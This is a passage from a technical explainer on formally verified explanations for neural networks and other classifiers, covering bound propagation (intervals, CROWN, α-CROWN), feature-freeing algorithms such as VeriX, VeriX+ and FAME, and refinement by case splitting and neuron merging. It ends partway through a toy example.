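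Like lines, *zonotopes* keep track of dependencies. A zonotope represents each unit's value as a centre plus multiples of shared variables that range from −1 to 1, so two units that depend on the same input share its variable. On the two-input network above, Singh and colleagues obtain a lower bound of 0.11 on the margin with zonotopes and 0.2 with CROWN. A short calculation shows that 0.2 is the true minimum. Plain intervals also reach 0.2 if one subtracts the scores first, so a more elaborate shape does not always give a tighter bound.

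### Choosing the slopes

Every α between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, but some give much better bounds than others. Zhang and colleagues set α to 1 when u is at least |l| and to 0 otherwise, because this minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. On the three-input network with x3 held at 1, the lower bound as a function of the slope is

−0.15 − 2·|α − 0.375|.

The first ReLU's range is −2 to 2, so the rule gives α = 1 and a bound of −1.4, which is worse than the −0.9 from intervals. Fast-Lin, an earlier method, makes the lower line parallel to the chord, which here gives α = 0.5 and a bound of −0.4. The rule of Zhang and colleagues gives the best line for one ReLU considered alone, but the margin depends on how that ReLU's error combines with the other's.

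The rule does better on real networks. Zhang and colleagues measured the largest radius at which each method could prove that the network would not switch its classification of an image to a randomly chosen wrong class. On a handwritten-digit network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, their rule increased the average radius by 21%, from 0.0082 with Fast-Lin to 0.0100, but average computing time rose from 1.5 to 3.6 seconds. The larger radius is still a fifth of the 0.05 that Boumazouza and colleagues used for explanations of digits, although the networks differ and an explanation also holds some pixels fixed.

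A later version, α-CROWN, treats the slopes as adjustable parameters. The algorithm, as described in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), computes the bound, finds how it changes with each slope, moves the slopes a little in the direction that improves it, resets any slope that has left the range from 0 to 1, and repeats. Each round requires another full backward pass. On the three-input network, this search would move α from 1 towards 0.375. Every intermediate choice of slopes gives a sound bound, so the user can stop the search at any time. According to *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, α-CROWN is the basis of the verifier that won the annual neural network verification competition every year from 2021 to 2025.

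*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) writes α-CROWN as a recursion, which makes its soundness easy to see. Suppose we already have a valid lower bound for any weighted sum of one layer's outputs. Replacing the next layer's ReLUs with lines turns a weighted sum of that layer's outputs into a weighted sum of the earlier layer's outputs plus a constant, which we can already bound. The algorithm then takes the largest bound over the allowed slopes, which is valid because every allowed choice of slopes gives a valid bound.

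The simple slope rule can give a looser bound when the input region shrinks. This matters for explanations, because people expect that fixing more of the input will make a proof easier. Suppose that in the three-input network x3 is 1, x1 is between −1 and 1, and x2 is between −1 and 0.99. The first ReLU's range is −2 to 1.99, so the rule picks slope 0, and the lower bound is −0.89. If x2's interval shrinks to −0.98 to 0.99, the range becomes −1.98 to 1.99, the rule switches to slope 1, and the lower bound falls to −1.38. Both bounds are sound. Either keeping the old slope or optimising the slope would avoid the drop.

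### Where linear bounds lose precision

No choice of α proves {x3} sufficient on the three-input network, because the chord overestimates the second ReLU. At x1 + x2 = 0, this ReLU has input −0.5 and output 0, but its chord has the value 0.75. Subtracting 0.75 instead of 0 lowers the margin from its true value of 0.6 to −0.15.

A better lower line can't fix this. A linear-programming solver, which finds the lowest value of a linear function under linear constraints, can use both extreme lower lines at once, ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) ≥ z. Together with the chord, these lines form a triangle, the smallest convex shape that contains the ReLU's graph over its range. On the three-input network, the solver's minimum would also be −0.15, at x1 + x2 = 0. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) describes CROWN as a greedy method for solving this linear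 program that chooses each neuron's lines independently. Optimising the slope gives the same bound as the solver in this example, but the gap between the triangle and the ReLU remains unless the region is split into cases, which can close it.

The chord is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where they differ by |l|·u / (u − l). For the second ReLU, whose input ranges from −2.5 to 1.5, this difference is 0.94. Holding x1 at 1 narrows the range to −0.5 to 1.5, which reduces the greatest difference to 0.375, and also makes the first ReLU stable. The linear bound is then lowest at x1 + x2 = 0. This is an end of the second ReLU's new range, where the chord meets the ReLU, so the error there is zero. Fixing one more feature therefore improves the linear bound from −0.15 to the exact value, while the interval bound stays at −0.9.

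Errors accumulate in deep networks because a loose bound in one layer gives the next layer's ReLUs wider ranges, so more of them are unstable and their chords lie further from the ReLU function. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the effects of poor slopes compound through the later layers. Boetius and colleagues point out that linear bounds add no error when all the layers are linear, and that the lower and upper bounds coincide when the input box is a single point. A candidate explanation that includes every feature reduces the box to a point, so the bound equals the model's actual margin and the proof always succeeds.

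How loose the bounds are also depends on how the network was trained. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, acknowledge that interval bounds can be quite weak for networks in general, but when they included the bounds in the training objective, the networks adapted until the bounds were tight. Training this way doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing network. A method's success on specially trained networks may therefore not carry over to ordinary ones.

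### What carries over from the bounds to the model

The containment proof supports one kind of inference, called the *transfer rule*. If a claim about all inputs of interest holds on the approximation, it also holds on the model, because A_K contains every output the model can produce from those inputs. The rule applies to sufficiency and to any other claim of this kind.

A sound approximation cannot prove that some input flips the model's prediction, because the counterexample may exist only in the approximation. Proving it requires running the model on a concrete input.

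The bounds can help identify which input to try. With x3 held at 1 and α = 1, the linear function is lowest at (−1, −1, 1), which is again a spurious counterexample. With x1 and x2 held at 1, it is lowest at (1, 1, −1), where the prediction does flip.

One failed candidate counterexample does not show that a set is sufficient, since another input may still flip the prediction. A verifier that finds neither a positive lower bound nor a real counterexample has to return "unknown".

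### Tree ensembles

The containment argument also applies to models other than neural networks, such as decision trees. A decision tree divides the input space into boxes, one for each leaf, and returns a fixed value in each. The lowest and highest values among the leaves whose boxes overlap a region bound the tree's output over that region, because any input in the region falls into one of those leaves. An ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees, so adding the trees' lower bounds gives a lower bound on the total. For a classifier, it is again better to subtract the two classes' scores at each leaf before taking the minimum.

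Adding the trees' bounds ignores dependencies between the trees, just as using intervals in a network ignores dependencies there. Suppose x is between 0 and 1. One tree returns 1 when x is below 0.5 and −1 otherwise, and a second returns −0.5 when x is below 0.5 and 1.5 otherwise. Their sum is always 0.5, but adding their bounds gives a range from −1.5 to 2.5, because the two lowest leaves belong to different halves of the interval.

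Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2021), in *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles*, describe VoTE, a tool that starts with a sound set of outputs for the ensemble and tightens it when necessary. A separate checker compares this set with the claim and returns "pass", "fail" or "unsure". If the result is "unsure", VoTE picks one tree and cuts the region along the boundaries of that tree's leaves, so that the tree has a single value on each piece. It then checks each piece again. In the example, one cut at 0.5 leaves two pieces, and both trees are constant on each, so the bound is exactly 0.5. After VoTE has cut along every tree, the ensemble has a single output on each remaining piece, so the tool always reaches an answer given enough time. The depth of the recursion is at most the number of trees, which keeps memory use low, but the number of pieces can multiply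 with each tree.

### Support vector machines

A support vector machine scores an input by its similarity to certain training examples, called support vectors. The score is

b + Σ cᵢ·K(sᵢ, x),

where sᵢ is a support vector, K measures similarity, and the constants b and cᵢ come from training. If K is the ordinary product of the two vectors, the score reduces to one weighted sum of the features. Each feature then appears only once, and the interval bound on the score is exact.

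A common alternative is K(sᵢ, x) = exp(−γ·d²), where d is the distance between sᵢ and x and γ is a positive constant. To bound it over the box, we first find the smallest and largest squared difference between x and sᵢ within each feature's interval. Summing the smallest values and the largest values separately gives the exact range of d², because each feature appears in only one term. The exponential falls as d² grows, so the largest d² gives the lowest similarity and the smallest d² gives the highest. To get a sound lower bound on the score, we multiply each cᵢ by the lowest similarity if cᵢ is positive and by the highest if it is negative, then add the results to b.

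The range computed for each similarity is exact, so the only error comes from adding the ranges. Take a single feature x between 0 and 1, with support vectors at 0 and 1, constants of 1, γ = 1 and b = −1. Each similarity is between 0.368 and 1, which gives a lower bound of 0.368 + 0.368 − 1 = −0.264 on the score. But x can't be far from both support vectors at once. The true score is lowest at the two ends, where it is 1 + 0.368 − 1 = 0.368. The score is therefore always positive and the prediction never changes, but we can't prove this from the interval bound because it is negative.

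### Exact compilation

In some cases one can replace the model with a simpler object that has no error. A *decision diagram* tests features one at a time, like a decision tree, except that different branches can lead to the same later test. For a model with yes-or-no features, one can start from the full tree of all possible inputs, merge any two parts that give the same answers, and remove any test whose two branches lead to the same place. Neither step changes the answer for any input, so the finished diagram matches the model exactly, and its lower and upper bounds coincide.

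The model in the earlier example predicts 1 when at least two of the features a, b and c are present. Its full tree has seven tests: one on a, two on b and four on c. If a and b are both present or both absent, c does not matter. In the other two cases, the answer depends only on c, so they can share one test, and the diagram needs only four tests.

We can check whether a set of features is sufficient by following only the matching branch at each fixed feature and both branches at each free one. The set is sufficient if none of these paths ends in the opposite answer. With a and b fixed as present, every path ends in 1. With only a fixed, the path through "b absent" and "c absent" ends in 0. Since each feature appears at most once on a path, this path describes an actual input, and that input flips the model's prediction. So if the diagram is exact, whatever the check shows about a set's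 sufficiency also holds for the model.

If the inputs of the three-input network could only be −1 or 1, its diagram would test only x3. At the eight possible inputs, the margin is 0.6 or 1.1 when x3 is 1, and −0.6 or −0.1 when x3 is −1. The diagram would therefore prove {x3} sufficient, while linear bounds on the full cube do not, because their lower bound on the margin is −0.15. But the diagram would cover only those eight inputs, not the values in between.

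For some models, the diagram grows exponentially with the number of features, no matter how the tests are ordered. Even when the diagram is small, building it requires exact reasoning about the model over every input. This computation is easier to justify when many predictions need explaining, because the same diagram can be used to explain all of them.

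## Finding a sufficient set of features from the bounds

A lower bound on the margin can prove that one particular set of features is sufficient. An input with n features has 2ⁿ such sets, so nobody can test them all for an image. The *deletion algorithm* needs only one test per feature:

1. Fix every feature at its actual value.
2. Free the next feature, so that it varies over the region together with all the features freed so far.
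3. Bound the margin from below. If the bound is positive, leave the feature free. If not, fix it again and do not return to it.
4. When every feature has had its turn, return the ones that are still fixed.

The full set of features is always sufficient, and step 3 frees a feature only after proving that the remaining fixed features are still sufficient. The fixed set is therefore sufficient at the end and at any earlier point where the user stops.

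In *VeriX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) used this algorithm to explain image classifiers, with an exact verifier for the test in step 3. They prove that the resulting set is sufficient if the verifier is sound, and minimal if it is also complete. With a complete verifier, the algorithm keeps a feature fixed only if freeing it would add an input with a different prediction to the region. That input stays in the region as later steps free more features, so the feature cannot be dropped from the final set.

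### A listed feature may be irrelevant

On the three-input network, the outcome depends on which bounds the algorithm uses and in which order it tries the features.

| Bounds | Order tried | Lower bound at each test | Features left fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | x1, x2, x3 | −0.9, −0.9, −0.1 | x1, x2, x3 |
| Linear, best slopes | x1, x2, x3 | 0.6, −0.15, −0.6 | x2, x3 |
| Linear, best slopes | x2, x1, x3 | 0.6, −0.15, −0.6 | x1, x3 |
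| Exact minimum | x1, x2, x3 | 0.6, 0.6, −0.6 | x3 |

Interval bounds cannot free any feature, whatever the order. The linear relaxation frees whichever of x1 and x2 comes first, but then cannot prove that the other may vary as well. If x1 comes first, the result is {x2, x3}, an abstract explanation from which neither feature can be dropped on the approximation. On the model itself, x3 must be fixed but x2 need not be, and the output does not show this difference. Fixing x2 and x3 guarantees the prediction, but it does not follow that the prediction depends on x2.

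The same effect can be large on real networks. Wu and colleagues ran VeriX on handwritten digits with an exact verifier and with DeepPoly, which computes linear bounds much like CROWN's. With DeepPoly, the average explanation grew from 180.6 to 330.8 of the 784 pixels, and the average time fell from 175 to 106 seconds. On traffic signs they used a ball a tenth as wide, which made the bounds tighter. The average explanation grew only from 357.0 to 385.2 pixels, but DeepPoly saved no time. The exact verifier timed out on any test that took longer than 300 seconds, so even its explanations may not be minimal.

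One remedy is to report features with a real counterexample separately from undecided ones, and to let the undecided features vary in later searches. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) illustrates this method on a small tumour classifier with nine inputs. The standard deletion algorithm lists three features, but the verifier finds a real counterexample for only one of them and runs out of time on the other two. The new method finds counterexamples for three features and leaves one undecided. One of those three is a feature that the standard run had freed. It can flip the prediction only in combination with changes that the standard run did not allow, so a counterexample does not mean quite the same thing in the two lists.

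### Features that can be freed alone but not together

The deletion algorithm is slow because each test has to wait for the one before. A tempting shortcut is to test every feature separately, in parallel, and free all those that pass. This is unsound. Suppose the margin is

ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − 0.5,

with both inputs between −1 and 1, and the input to explain is (1, 1). If only x1 varies, the margin is at least 0 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the same holds if only x2 varies. If both vary, the margin falls to −0.5 at (−1, −1). Each feature passes its own test, but freeing both would leave an empty explanation that is false. The correct minimal explanations are {x1} and {x2}.

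Fixing features in parallel is safe. If freeing a feature in addition to those already free allows a counterexample, the same counterexample remains when more features are freed. A program can therefore test the remaining features in parallel and permanently fix each one that yields a counterexample.

A verifier can also free several features soundly if it tests them as a block. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this in VeriX+, the successor to VeriX. VeriX+ frees the first half of the remaining features and runs one test. If the test passes, they all stay free. If it fails, VeriX+ splits that half and tries again. With an exact verifier, this gives the same result as freeing the features one by one in the same order. On a small convolutional network for digits, the search cut the average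 time from 399 to 46 seconds. The saving depends on having long runs of irrelevant features. If every feature belongs in the explanation, the search takes about one and a half times as many tests as plain deletion.

### The batch certificate

FAME (formal abstract minimal explanation), which Boumazouza and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, also frees features in batches, but chooses each batch with much less computation. Unlike a pass-or-fail answer, a linear bound indicates how close a feature came to breaking the proof, because its coefficients show how much each feature can lower the bound.

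For each rival class i, let Lᵢ be a linear function that never exceeds the predicted class's score minus the score of class i anywhere in the region. Call its value at the explained input, Lᵢ(x), the *budget* Bᵢ. The *cost* cᵢⱼ is the most that feature j can lower Lᵢ by moving away from its actual value. If the coefficient wᵢⱼ is positive, the cost is wᵢⱼ times the distance from xⱼ down to its lowest allowed value. If it is negative, the cost is its absolute value times the distance up to the highest. A set A of features can be freed together if

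Σ cᵢⱼ (over the features j in A) < Bᵢ for every rival class i.

The proof takes one line. If x′ differs from x only in features from A, then

Lᵢ(x′) = Bᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼ(x′ⱼ − xⱼ) ≥ Bᵢ − Σ cᵢⱼ > 0,

with both sums over A. Every rival therefore scores lower than the predicted class at x′, which means that the features outside A are sufficient. Boumazouza and colleagues write the condition with the signs reversed and also allow the two sides to be equal, which would admit a tie between two classes.

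Once the coefficients are known, checking another set requires only addition. If any budget is zero or negative, the relaxation is too loose to free any features.

Finding the largest set that fits is a *knapsack problem*, in which one packs as many items as possible without exceeding a capacity. Here the items are features, and there is one capacity per rival class. With a single rival, the best choice is to add the features that use the least capacity until no more fit. With several rivals, the problem is NP-hard. FAME can use an exact solver, but it normally uses a greedy rule. The rule finds the largest share of any one capacity that each feature would use, then takes the feature for which this share is smallest.

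In an example from Boumazouza and colleagues, the budgets are 10 and 20, and three features use (2, 8), (7, 4) and (3, 3) of them. Their largest shares of either budget are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3, so the rule takes the third feature first. If we continue the example, the rule next takes the first feature, which brings the total to (5, 11). Adding the second would bring it to (12, 15) and exceed the first budget, so that feature stays fixed. No other choice would take more than two features here, but the rule does not always take as many as possible. With budgets of 1 and 1 and features that use (0.5, 0.5), (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6), it takes the first feature and then has no room for either of the others, although those two would have fitted together.

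### Limiting how many features change

On the three-input network, a relaxation computed over the whole cube does not allow any feature to be freed. With the first ReLU's lower slope set to 1, the linear bound is 0.6·x3 + 0.625·(x1 + x2) − 0.75, which equals 1.1 at (1, 1, 1). Freeing x1, x2 or x3 can lower the bound by 1.25, 1.25 or 1.2 respectively, so freeing any one of them could make it negative. No other choice of that slope allows a feature to be freed.

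The relaxation is loose because it has to hold when all the features move at once, even if we want to free only one. FAME therefore computes it over a smaller region, in which at most m features differ from their actual values. This narrows the ranges of the ReLU inputs, because we now find the lowest value of a weighted sum by subtracting only the m largest possible decreases instead of all of them. With m = 1, x1 + x2 cannot fall below 0, so the first ReLU is stable and the bound becomes 0.6·x3 + 0.25·(x1 + x2). Freeing x1 or x2 now uses only 0.5 of the budget, which is still 1.1, so FAME can free either of them.

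It cannot free both, although their total cost of 1.0 is within the budget, because the new bound holds only when at most one feature changes. The proof requires this size limit, but the published pseudocode can add a feature to a batch that already has m, which makes m + 1. For example, consider the margin 0.5 − ReLU(−x1 − x2) at (1, 1), with inputs between −1 and 1. When only one input changes, the ReLU returns 0, so both costs are 0 and the pseudocode with m = 1 frees both features. But at (−1, −1) the margin is −1.5. Requiring the batch to have fewer than m features before each addition fixes this.

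FAME then repeats the process. In each round it tries every m from 1 up to the number of features still fixed, keeps the largest batch, and recomputes the bounds for a region in which the freed features vary along with at most m others. It stops when a round frees nothing. Features freed in earlier rounds still vary, so they must count against the new budgets too, but the pseudocode starts each round's sum from zero. Both errors may be only in the paper, not in the implementation. Anyone implementing the method can guard against them by computing a final bound with exactly the freed features varying and checking that it is positive.

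The second round fails on the three-input network because, with x1 free and x2 allowed to change, x1 + x2 can again fall to −2, and the relaxation is as loose as before. FAME returns {x2, x3} or {x1, x3}, the same sets the deletion algorithm finds with linear bounds.

After the last round, FAME tests the remaining features with CROWN, either using the block search from VeriX+ or trying them one at a time. Boumazouza and colleagues call the result a minimal abstract explanation. They prove that no single further feature can be freed using the same bounds, but freeing two at once may still be possible. For example, the margin 0.5 + ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) is never below 0.5. Suppose the input is (1, 1) and each feature can vary between −1 and 1. If only one varies, the ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 1, CROWN's usual rule picks slope 1, and the lower bound is −0.5. If both vary, the range is −3 to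 1, the rule picks slope 0, and the lower bound is 0.5. Testing one feature at a time therefore keeps both, although CROWN can prove that neither is needed by freeing them together. Boumazouza and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but their illustration relies on a feature with a negative cost, which their definition does not allow.

### FAME against VeriX+

Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+ on four small networks that the developers of VeriX+ had trained, two for MNIST digits and two for the ten most frequent classes of GTSRB traffic signs. Each pair has one fully connected network (FC), with two hidden layers of ten neurons, and one convolutional network (CNN). Each cell below gives the average number of features in the explanation and the average time in seconds, over the non-robust cases among 100 images from each dataset.

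| Method | MNIST-FC | MNIST-CNN | GTSRB-FC | GTSRB-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX+ alone | 280.16 (13.87) | 159.78 (56.72) | 313.42 (56.18) | 338.28 (185.03) |
| FAME, one round, exact solver | 441.05 (4.4) | 181.24 (5.59) | 236.85 (9.68) | 372.66 (12.45) |
| FAME, one round, greedy | 448.37 (0.35) | 190.29 (0.51) | 243.18 (0.97) | 379.34 (1.35) |
| FAME, repeated, exact solver | 229.73 (14.30) | 124.9 (12.35) | 331.84 (12.28) | 322.42 (17.63) |
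| FAME, repeated, greedy | 225.14 (8.78) | 122.09 (5.6) | 332.74 (5.26) | 322.42 (7.42) |
| Repeated greedy, then VeriX+ | 224.41 (13.72) | 113.53 (33.75) | 332.66 (9.26) | 322.42 (138.12) |

In a single round, the greedy rule frees only six to nine fewer features than the exact solver and takes about a tenth of the time. Over repeated rounds, it sometimes produces a smaller explanation than the exact solver, because freeing the most features in one round does not necessarily lead to the best later rounds.

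The headline result is for GTSRB-CNN, where FAME finds an explanation of 322 features in 7.4 seconds, compared with 338 features in 185 seconds for VeriX+. This is 25 times faster, but FAME's explanation is not proven minimal for the model. Getting a proven minimal one requires finishing with VeriX+, which brings the total to 138 seconds, about a quarter less than VeriX+ alone. On MNIST-FC, the complete pipeline saves almost no time.

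Boumazouza and colleagues write that FAME "consistently produces smaller explanations than VeriX+". Their table supports this for three of the four networks. On GTSRB-FC, FAME followed by VeriX+ gives 332.66 features, 6% more than the 313.42 from VeriX+ alone, though in a sixth of the time. Also on GTSRB-FC, a single greedy round leaves 243 features fixed, while repeated rounds leave 333. Repeated rounds only add to the free set, and the first of them tries every value of m, so they should leave no more features fixed than a single round does. Boumazouza and colleagues do not explain this reversal, and without an explanation the GTSRB-FC figures are weak evidence for either tool.

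The baseline is also uncertain. Wu and colleagues reported average explanation sizes for VeriX+ of 179.5 on MNIST-FC and 100.8 on MNIST-CNN. The rerun for FAME, at the same radii and with the same type of search, got 280.16 and 159.78, more than 50% higher. Against the published figures, FAME's final explanations for digits are larger than those of VeriX+, by 25% and 13%. On GTSRB-FC the two are nearly equal (332.66 for FAME and 333.6 for VeriX+), and on GTSRB-CNN FAME's are still smaller (322.42 against 355.8). These comparisons are loose because the two teams may have used different images or settings, but the claim that FAME gives smaller explanations on digits depends on the higher averages from the rerun.

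### How far from minimal

Boumazouza and colleagues also estimated how many features in FAME's explanations the model does not need. While letting the features FAME had already freed vary, they freed each remaining feature in turn and ran an adversarial attack, a fast search for an input that flips the prediction. A feature has to stay if the attack succeeds and is undecided if it fails. The number of undecided features is an upper limit on how many more could be dropped. VeriX+ then tests the undecided features with an exact verifier.

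On average, the attack left 44.21 features undecided on MNIST-FC, 104.09 on MNIST-CNN, 11.93 on GTSRB-FC and 219.57 on GTSRB-CNN. Boumazouza and colleagues call the MNIST figures the average "distance to minimality", but the table shows much smaller actual reductions. The final VeriX+ run cut the average explanation by 0.73 features on MNIST-FC, 8.56 on MNIST-CNN, 0.08 on GTSRB-FC and none on GTSRB-CNN.

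Almost all the features FAME kept seem to be necessary, which would be a very good result for the bounds. The GTSRB-CNN result may be less favorable, however, because VeriX+ keeps a feature both when the verifier finds a counterexample and when it returns "unknown". The published averages do not separate the two cases, so some of the 220 undecided features may have been kept only because the verifier could not decide them.

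### The order of features and the choice among explanations

Even with exact verification, the deletion algorithm returns only one of the minimal explanations, and the order in which it tries the features determines which one. Wu and colleagues compared random orders with an order based on sensitivity, which is how much the predicted class's score changes when a single pixel is set to zero or inverted. Freeing the least sensitive pixels first gave explanations averaging 180.6 pixels on digits, against 294.2 for random orders. A likely reason, as with the knapsack, is that each freed pixel uses up some of the margin, so starting with those that use the least lets the algorithm free more.

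VeriX+ uses bounds to choose the order in which it processes features. It frees each feature alone within ε, computes a lower bound on the predicted class's score, and starts with the features that have the highest bounds. On GTSRB-FC, Wu and colleagues found that changing the order this way, with the same network, radius and verifier, reduced the average explanation from 529.4 to 333.6 pixels. If every verification succeeded, the explanations from both orders are minimal, even though their average sizes differ by almost 200 pixels.

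FAME computes its own feature order. Its greedy rule ranks features by cost, the ranking changes from round to round, and the final tests still go through the remaining features in some sequence. This description is more accurate than Boumazouza and colleagues' claim that FAME removes the need for an order. They see that need as circular, because a good order requires knowing which features matter.

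A single prediction can have more than 500,000 minimal explanations. Törnblom, Karlsson and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025), in *Finding Minimum-Cost Explanations for Predictions made by Tree Ensembles*, found several such cases after building a test fast enough to list all the minimal explanations for some predictions. Only a small portion of these explanations had the smallest possible size, and those were much shorter than the rest. Törnblom and colleagues therefore search for an explanation that minimises a cost chosen by the user. This search is feasible for their tree ensembles, but Wu and colleagues consider that finding a smallest explanation generally takes too much computation for networks.

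Wu, Wu and Barrett suggest that an explanation of a skin-disease classifier could reveal bias by including skin tone. This inference holds if the explanation is truly minimal, because removing skin tone from the set must then allow some input that flips the prediction. Restoring only the original skin tone in that input gives an input that the full explanation covers, so the original prediction returns. Changing skin tone alone therefore changes the model's prediction there. The inference fails for an abstract explanation, which may include skin tone only because the bounds were loose.

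In either case, the absence of skin tone from the explanation proves little about whether it plays a part in the prediction. In the example with margin ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − 0.5, the explanation {x1} omits x2, but {x2} explains the same prediction equally well. To show that a feature plays no part, one would have to show that it appears in no minimal explanation.

### Whether hundreds of pixels explain anything

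The final explanations for MNIST-FC contain an average of 224 of the 784 pixels, or 29%. Boumazouza and colleagues argue that once a verifier guarantees sufficiency, size is the only remaining measure of quality, and smaller is strictly better. That makes sense for comparing tools at a fixed radius, but it doesn't show that a person can learn anything from a list of 224 pixels.

Sufficient sets are large partly because of how the models work. In a VeriX explanation of a handwritten "2", many of the pixels are dark background that must stay dark to keep the network from classifying the image as a 0 or a 3. A person would tend to overlook those pixels, so including them is informative. Colouring the pixels makes the set easier to read. VeriX obtains a counterexample for each feature it keeps when its verifier can decide the test. Wu and colleagues use these counterexamples to colour the explanation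 of a "1" according to whether a pixel helps to rule out an 8, a 5 or a 2. In another picture, they lower the radius in steps and colour each pixel by the step at which it becomes free, which makes the outline of a 0 visible.

The sets can become useless with larger networks and radii. De Palma and colleagues show an explanation of one digit at ε = 0.25, for a network with about 230,000 ReLUs, and judge that it covers too much of the image to be meaningful. They found real counterexamples for only a few pixels, and these pixels suggest a recognisable change from one digit to another. Both pictures are single examples, and Wu and colleagues leave to future work whether people find such explanations useful.

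The size of an explanation can be informative even when its contents are not. On MNIST-FC, Wu and colleagues found that explanations averaged 177 pixels when the network was right and 399 when it was wrong. A simple classifier that used explanation size and the network's confidence identified wrong predictions with 82% accuracy, on a sample in which half the predictions were wrong. They also tested MNIST-CNN on photographs and traffic signs, which it had not been trained to recognise. Explanation size separated these from digits better than confidence did, scoring 93% and 98%, where guessing would score 50%. But VeriX+ took about 42 seconds to produce an explanation for that network, while the confidence score requires no extra computation.

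## Refining the approximation until the explanation is minimal

On the three-input network, the search with linear bounds ended at {x2, x3} or {x1, x3}, although {x3} alone is sufficient. The extra feature stayed only because the bounds were loose. A program can often remove such features from the explanation by tightening the approximation whenever a test fails and then repeating the test.

A test on a sound approximation has three possible outcomes. A positive lower bound proves that the feature can be freed. Otherwise, the program takes an input at which the approximation allows a margin of zero or less and runs the model on it. If the model's prediction changes, the counterexample is real and the feature must stay fixed. If the prediction stays the same, the counterexample is spurious and the test is inconclusive. In that case, *refinement* tightens the approximation while keeping it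 sound, and the program repeats the test. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes this loop as a common part of model checking (the automatic verification of hardware and software designs) that researchers have since applied to neural networks.

### Splitting the region into cases

With x3 held at 1 and the other two inputs free, the best linear bound on the margin is −0.15, and the counterexample at (−1, −1, 1) is spurious. One refinement is to split the region by the sign of s = x1 + x2:

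- If s is zero or more, both ReLUs have the same ranges as when x1 was held at 1. The linear bound is again 0.6 + 0.25·s, which is never below 0.6.
- If s is negative, both ReLUs return 0 and the margin is exactly 0.6.

Every input belongs to one of these cases, so the lower bound rises from −0.15 to 0.6, and the deletion algorithm can free x1 and x2 together. It then tries to free x3 as well, but the model's margin at (1, 1, −1) is −0.1, so this counterexample is real and x3 has to stay. The search returns {x3}, the minimal explanation of the model itself.

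The improvement comes from the second ReLU's narrower range. If the program used the sign of s only to settle the first ReLU and kept the old chord for the second, the bound would still be −0.15 in both cases. Splitting on the second ReLU, at s = 0.5, gives a bound of 0.6 without recomputing any range, because that ReLU's chord caused the error. The bound can therefore depend as much on which ReLU the program splits as on how many splits it makes.

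Verifiers automate this with *branch-and-bound*, which De Palma and colleagues describe step by step. The verifier keeps a list of unresolved cases. For each one, it searches for a real counterexample and computes a bound. If the bound is not positive, it picks a ReLU whose sign is still undetermined and splits the case in two, one for each sign. Once a case fixes the sign of every ReLU, the network is linear in that case, and a linear-programming solver can find the exact minimum. The method therefore always reaches an answer in principle, but n ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. In practice, verifiers set a time limit and return "unknown" when it runs out.

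Another method, from *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (2020), is to assume that the claim is false and look for a contradiction. Suppose the margin of the three-input network is zero or less for some input with x3 at 1. Together with the linear bounds on the two ReLUs, this implies that s is between −0.4 and 0.24. The second ReLU's input is then always negative, so the ReLU returns 0 and the margin is at least 0.6, which contradicts the assumption. This proves {x3} sufficient without any split. If the method reaches its stopping condition before finding a contradiction, it too returns "unknown".

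### Merging neurons with an error bound

Splitting keeps the whole network and adds cases, whereas the method of Bassan and colleagues (ICML 2025) starts from a much smaller network and restores neurons as the tests require.

The smaller network comes from merging neurons that behave alike. In *DeepAbstract* (2020), if two neurons give almost the same output on every input in a dataset, the program deletes one and adds its outgoing weight to the other's. That changes the network little on the dataset, but it gives no guarantee for other inputs. Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, add the guarantee. Their program first computes an interval [lᵢ, uᵢ] for each neuron's output over the region. It then deletes the neurons it wants to merge and replaces the constant b of each unit in the next layer with an interval:

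b + Σ wᵢ·[lᵢ, uᵢ] (over the merged neurons),

where wᵢ is the weight from merged neuron i to that unit.

In the original network, the merged neurons contribute Σ wᵢhᵢ to the unit, where hᵢ is neuron i's output. Each hᵢ lies in its interval, so the sum lies in the interval that the program added. The layer therefore meets the containment condition, and a set that is sufficient on the reduced network is sufficient on the original. Bassan and colleagues also allow the lower bound for the predicted class to equal the upper bound for another class. The soundness proof then holds only if ties go to the predicted class. Requiring a strict inequality would remove this condition.

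This proof shows that any neurons can be merged soundly, whether or not they are similar, and the error is small when their intervals are narrow. If we merge both ReLUs of the three-input network with x3 held at 1, the lower bound is −0.9, the same as with plain interval bounds. Restoring only one ReLU leaves the bound at −0.9, because each is useful only in combination with the other.

Saturated sigmoid neurons, whose outputs stay close to 0 or 1 throughout the region, are good candidates for merging. A ReLU neuron that always returns 0 can be removed without any error. Ladner and Althoff's program merges neurons whose intervals lie within a tolerance δ of a common value, and finds δ by binary search so that a chosen share of the neurons remains. A larger δ gives a smaller network but fewer successful proofs. On a digit-recognition network with six layers of 200 sigmoid neurons and ε = 0.005,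 Ladner and Althoff kept 24% of the neurons at δ = 0.1 and verified 69% of the images. At δ = 0.005 they kept 42% of the neurons and verified all the images.

A reduced network is valid only for the region used to compute its intervals and for subsets of that region. Freeing another feature enlarges the region, so a network built for one test may be unsound for the next. Bassan and colleagues therefore build a new reduced network for each feature. A single network built for the whole ball would be sound for every test, but usually less precise.

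### A toy network

Bassan and colleagues illustrate the method on a network with three inputs between 0 and 1. Call the inputs u1, u2 and u3. The hidden ReLUs and the class scores are

h1 = h2 = ReLU(2·u1 + 2·u2 + u3), h3 = ReLU(u1 + u2 + 5·u3),

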